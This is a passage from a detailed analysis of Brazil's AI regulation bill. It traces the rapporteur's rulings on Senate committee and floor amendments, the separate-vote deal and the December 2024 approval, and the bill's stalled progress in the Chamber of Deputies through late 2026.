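Gomes's rulings do not connect the new wording on abuse material with amendment 157, which deals with the circulation of content online. Nucleo reports that he rejected 157 but said it had led to "improvements", and that he spoke of "contextual use" and "dynamism" to defend a softer approach. On 5 December he used those terms about three other amendments, 166 and 170 by Mecias de Jesus and 186 by Lucas. He rejected all three but said they had prompted improvements to articles 13, 14 and 16, so they are more likely than 157 to be the source of the new wording. His opinion of 3 December may have grouped 157 with them, which would explain Nucleo's report. He was also arguing for a high-risk list that regulators can extend, which is hardly the softer approach Nucleo describes.

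Amendment 153 has a more plausible link to child safety. Carvalho's amendment 189 would have classed as high-risk the large-scale distribution of content by online services that minors can use. Gomes rejected it, again citing article 13. But that article bans systems for making or spreading abuse material and does not cover other content a feed may show a child. Gomes had just taken recommendation systems off the high-risk list, and amendment 189 would have put many of them back.

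## The Senate floor vote and the Chamber of Deputies

The bill went to the Senate floor on 5 December, the day the committee approved it. Pacheco, who was presiding, postponed the vote to 10 December because several senators wanted time to read the text. By then senators had filed 45 floor amendments, numbers 200 to 244, none of them from Marcos Rogério.

Marcos Rogério probably had more to lose than to gain on the floor, since the text already contained most of the changes he had won. Senator Esperidião Amin of the Progressistas party proposed 30 of the 45 amendments and withdrew 14 of them. Gomes recommended rejecting the remaining 31, according to the Senate's transcript of the session.

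### Attempts to reopen amendment 153

Humberto Costa tried to reverse amendment 153's changes to the high-risk rules. His amendment 217 would have put the item on online services back on the high-risk list. His amendment 218 would have restored the deleted ground for adding new high-risk uses, along with article 31 on developers' duties before release. By contrast, Amin's amendment 201 would have removed every mention of information integrity, because he argued that the subject went beyond AI.

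Gomes rejected all three, mainly because the committee had already settled these questions. Information integrity would stay both as a foundation of the law and as a defined term. He also confirmed that the rule on reporting serious incidents was meant to protect information integrity.

As Gomes described them, neither of Costa's amendments changed article 77, which reserves the regulation of online content to specific legislation where free expression is at stake. If the Senate had adopted amendment 217, the law would have listed recommendation systems as high-risk while leaving much of their regulation to another law. A platform could then have argued that the high-risk duties didn't apply to its feed. Anyone who wants to bring feeds back into the bill has to change article 77 as well.

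### The separate-vote requests

On 10 December three parties each requested a separate vote on one floor amendment, which can save an amendment that the rapporteur has rejected.

The PT's request concerned amendment 243, by Rogério Carvalho and others. Gomes addressed it together with amendment 240, by Damares Alves, and described both as dealing with AI systems that pose risks to minors or involve explicit content without consent. He said the articles on banned and high-risk systems already covered the subject. This is reasonable for child sexual abuse material, but less convincing for explicit images of adults, which were not on the list of banned uses in June.

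The PL requested a separate vote on Carlos Portinho's amendment 229, one of six that would have changed or deleted the copyright rules. That vote would have been the last chance in the Senate to get something like what Marcos Rogério had sought with amendment 151.

Progressistas asked for a separate vote on Amin's amendment 239. Amin wanted the bill to state which systems are not high-risk, and read out five conditions:

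- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that people already do without AI;
- it detects patterns in decisions, or departures from them;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment;
- it brings greater benefits, in size and likelihood (he broke off before saying than what).

He offered these to Gomes almost as advice to the government, and told him to accept two or three if he couldn't accept them all. Gomes had already rejected the amendment, arguing that committee amendment 172, which was partly accepted, had strengthened the regulators' duty to account for their decisions to classify systems as high-risk.

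None of the three requests came to a vote. When Gomes began his report, he thanked Pacheco for ratifying an agreement, made alongside the postponement of the vote, under which "we" would withdraw all separate-vote requests. He said this did not harm the debate, because the Chamber of Deputies could improve the text and the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025. He later thanked the opposition parties for the agreement too.

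The opposition seems to have gained five more days and a promise of further review, while everyone gave up the chance to change the text immediately. The agreement can't have been very firm, since all three parties filed their requests on the day of the vote. During the debate, Portinho confirmed with Gomes that everyone was withdrawing their requests, then withdrew the PL's.

Costa was pleased, mostly because of the copyright rules. He had just been told there would be no separate votes, and he asked whether those rules wouldn't also benefit gospel and *sertanejo* (Brazilian country) musicians, so that the right would understand what was at stake for its own supporters. He still wanted human review of dismissals and a clear high-risk status for social networks, but he called the bill the best the Senate could produce at that moment and said he would vote for it.

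The deal protected the changes credited to Marcos Rogério's amendments 153, 157 and 158 and ended the attempt in the Senate to remove the copyright rules. He may not have helped make the deal. Neither Gomes nor Portinho mentioned him when discussing it, and he was not among the ten senators Pacheco listed to speak on the bill.

### The vote

Eduardo Girão, of the Novo party, tried one last time to delay the vote. He asked for a debate in the full Senate the following Monday, with a vote the day after, and named eleven organisations to invite, all business or industry groups. Pacheco refused, saying that the jurists had held 12 public hearings and the committee 14, and that the Senate had already held a floor debate on AI on 11 June.

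The Senate then approved Amendment 199. The Senate's procedural file lists no vote count and only four senators against: Girão, Cleitinho, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. This suggests a symbolic vote, in which the president asks those in favour to stay as they are and opponents have to make themselves known. Marcos Rogério did not record an objection, although Malta, from his own party, did. That is weaker evidence of support than a recorded vote in favour, and it doesn't show that he was in the room.

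A supplementary round followed at once. Nobody offered an amendment, so the text became final without another vote.

### New light on the earlier amendments

When Gomes rejected a floor amendment, he often compared it with committee amendments on the same subject. These comparisons help explain four of Marcos Rogério's amendments from June and July.

Amendment 73 targeted two definitions, probably those of "affected person or group" and "algorithmic impact assessment", since Gomes compared it with a floor amendment on those terms. Narrower definitions would have reduced the number of people with rights under the law, or the work an assessment involves. Gomes compared amendment 77 with one on human supervision, due diligence and auditability, and answered that these principles had to apply to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Marcos Rogério had presumably asked for the narrower scope.

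Gomes listed amendment 76 among those that had led the committee to debate precaution and prevention, and said that the committee had kept both. The principle that Marcos Rogério wanted to delete apparently survived, so the partial acceptance hardly seems a success.

On the floor, Gomes listed amendment 121, with amendments 101, 113, 153 and 165, among those that had led the committee to debate online services on the high-risk list. Marcos Rogério had probably raised the issue five months before amendment 153. The committee eventually removed online services from the list, as he had proposed, but amendment 121 still counts as rejected.

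Gomes also corrected the committee's lists to show amendments 165 and 183 as fully accepted. Amendment 153, credited with the same deletion, remained listed as partly accepted, perhaps because it proposed more than the deletion.

### The four provisions in the approved text

The file records only one floor change to the committee's text, in article 44. The four provisions that matter most for Marcos Rogério's amendments therefore passed as the committee had left them.

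| Provision | Floor amendment against it | Approved Senate text | Chamber, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk list without content recommendation | 217, rejected | Kept | Undecided |
| Narrower grounds for adding high-risk uses | 218, rejected | Kept | Undecided |
| Online speech reserved to specific legislation (art. 77) | None aimed at it | Kept | Undecided |
| Periodic review (art. 78) | None aimed at it | Kept | Undecided |

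(Amin's amendment 235 would have replaced the whole bill with 16 articles, including some on content recommendation. Gomes rejected that too.)

The change to article 44 affects some of these provisions indirectly. Amin had objected that, under the constitution, only the president of the Republic can start the creation of a body like the SIA, which he compared to Orwell's Big Brother. In response, Gomes changed the text so that it authorises the executive to create the SIA instead of creating it directly.

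If a government never sets up the SIA, the high-risk list may stay as Congress wrote it, with recommendation systems left out, and nobody will be responsible for reviewing the law. Article 77 would then matter less because it would have no new AI authority to restrain, though it would still bind existing regulators.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the vote. On 29 April the Chamber referred it to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of Progressistas as rapporteur, according to Senado Federal's transcript of a hearing on 3 August 2026. Deputy Luísa Canziani chairs the committee.

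The committee's work plan of 27 May, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), scheduled hearings from June to September, Ribeiro's opinion by 25 November and a committee vote before the end of the year. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September. The hearings kept to the schedule, but the opinion and the vote missed their deadlines.

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote on the bill. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta said the Chamber was still drafting its text and had to hold talks with the Senate before moving forward. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) identified the unfinished text as Ribeiro's report.

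The special committee had not met since November 2025, and Motta had indicated that a vote would come only after the October elections, according to a 9 August article by the public news agency Agência Brasil, cited by the music blog Interspace Music. A music blog is not the best source for this, but its account fits the hearing of 3 August, where the speaker said the committee had held its hearings and was now waiting.

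The elections have passed. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its progress there. By early December there was no sign of a vote, and Ribeiro's opinion had not appeared. All four provisions are therefore undecided, and the Senate's wording remains the starting point.

Motta's known reasons for waiting concern timing and agreement with the Senate, and it isn't clear from them what he or Ribeiro thinks of content recommendation or article 77. The clearest dispute over the bill's substance is about copyright, and the argument over the PL's amendment 229 has continued. Samira de Castro, president of the journalists' federation Fenaj, told Agência Brasil that the big technology companies were lobbying hard to remove the whole copyright part.

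The legislative procedure favours the text the Senate approved. If the Chamber passes the bill unchanged, it goes to the president for signature. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own version. Supporters would need a majority in both houses to put recommendation systems back on the high-risk list or to remove article 77. Motta also wants to agree on a text beforehand, which gives the Senate influence even earlier.

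The president could also veto parts of the bill, including article 77 or 78, subject to an override by Congress. Because a veto cannot restore words that Congress has left out, the deletions credited to amendment 153 are safer from a veto than the article that came from amendment 157, even though Gomes accepted 157 in full and 153 only in part.

Gomes had expected the Senate to be discussing the bill again by mid-2025. If the bill returns to the Senate in 2027, Marcos Rogério will probably not be there to defend his changes, because he takes office as governor of Rondônia in January.
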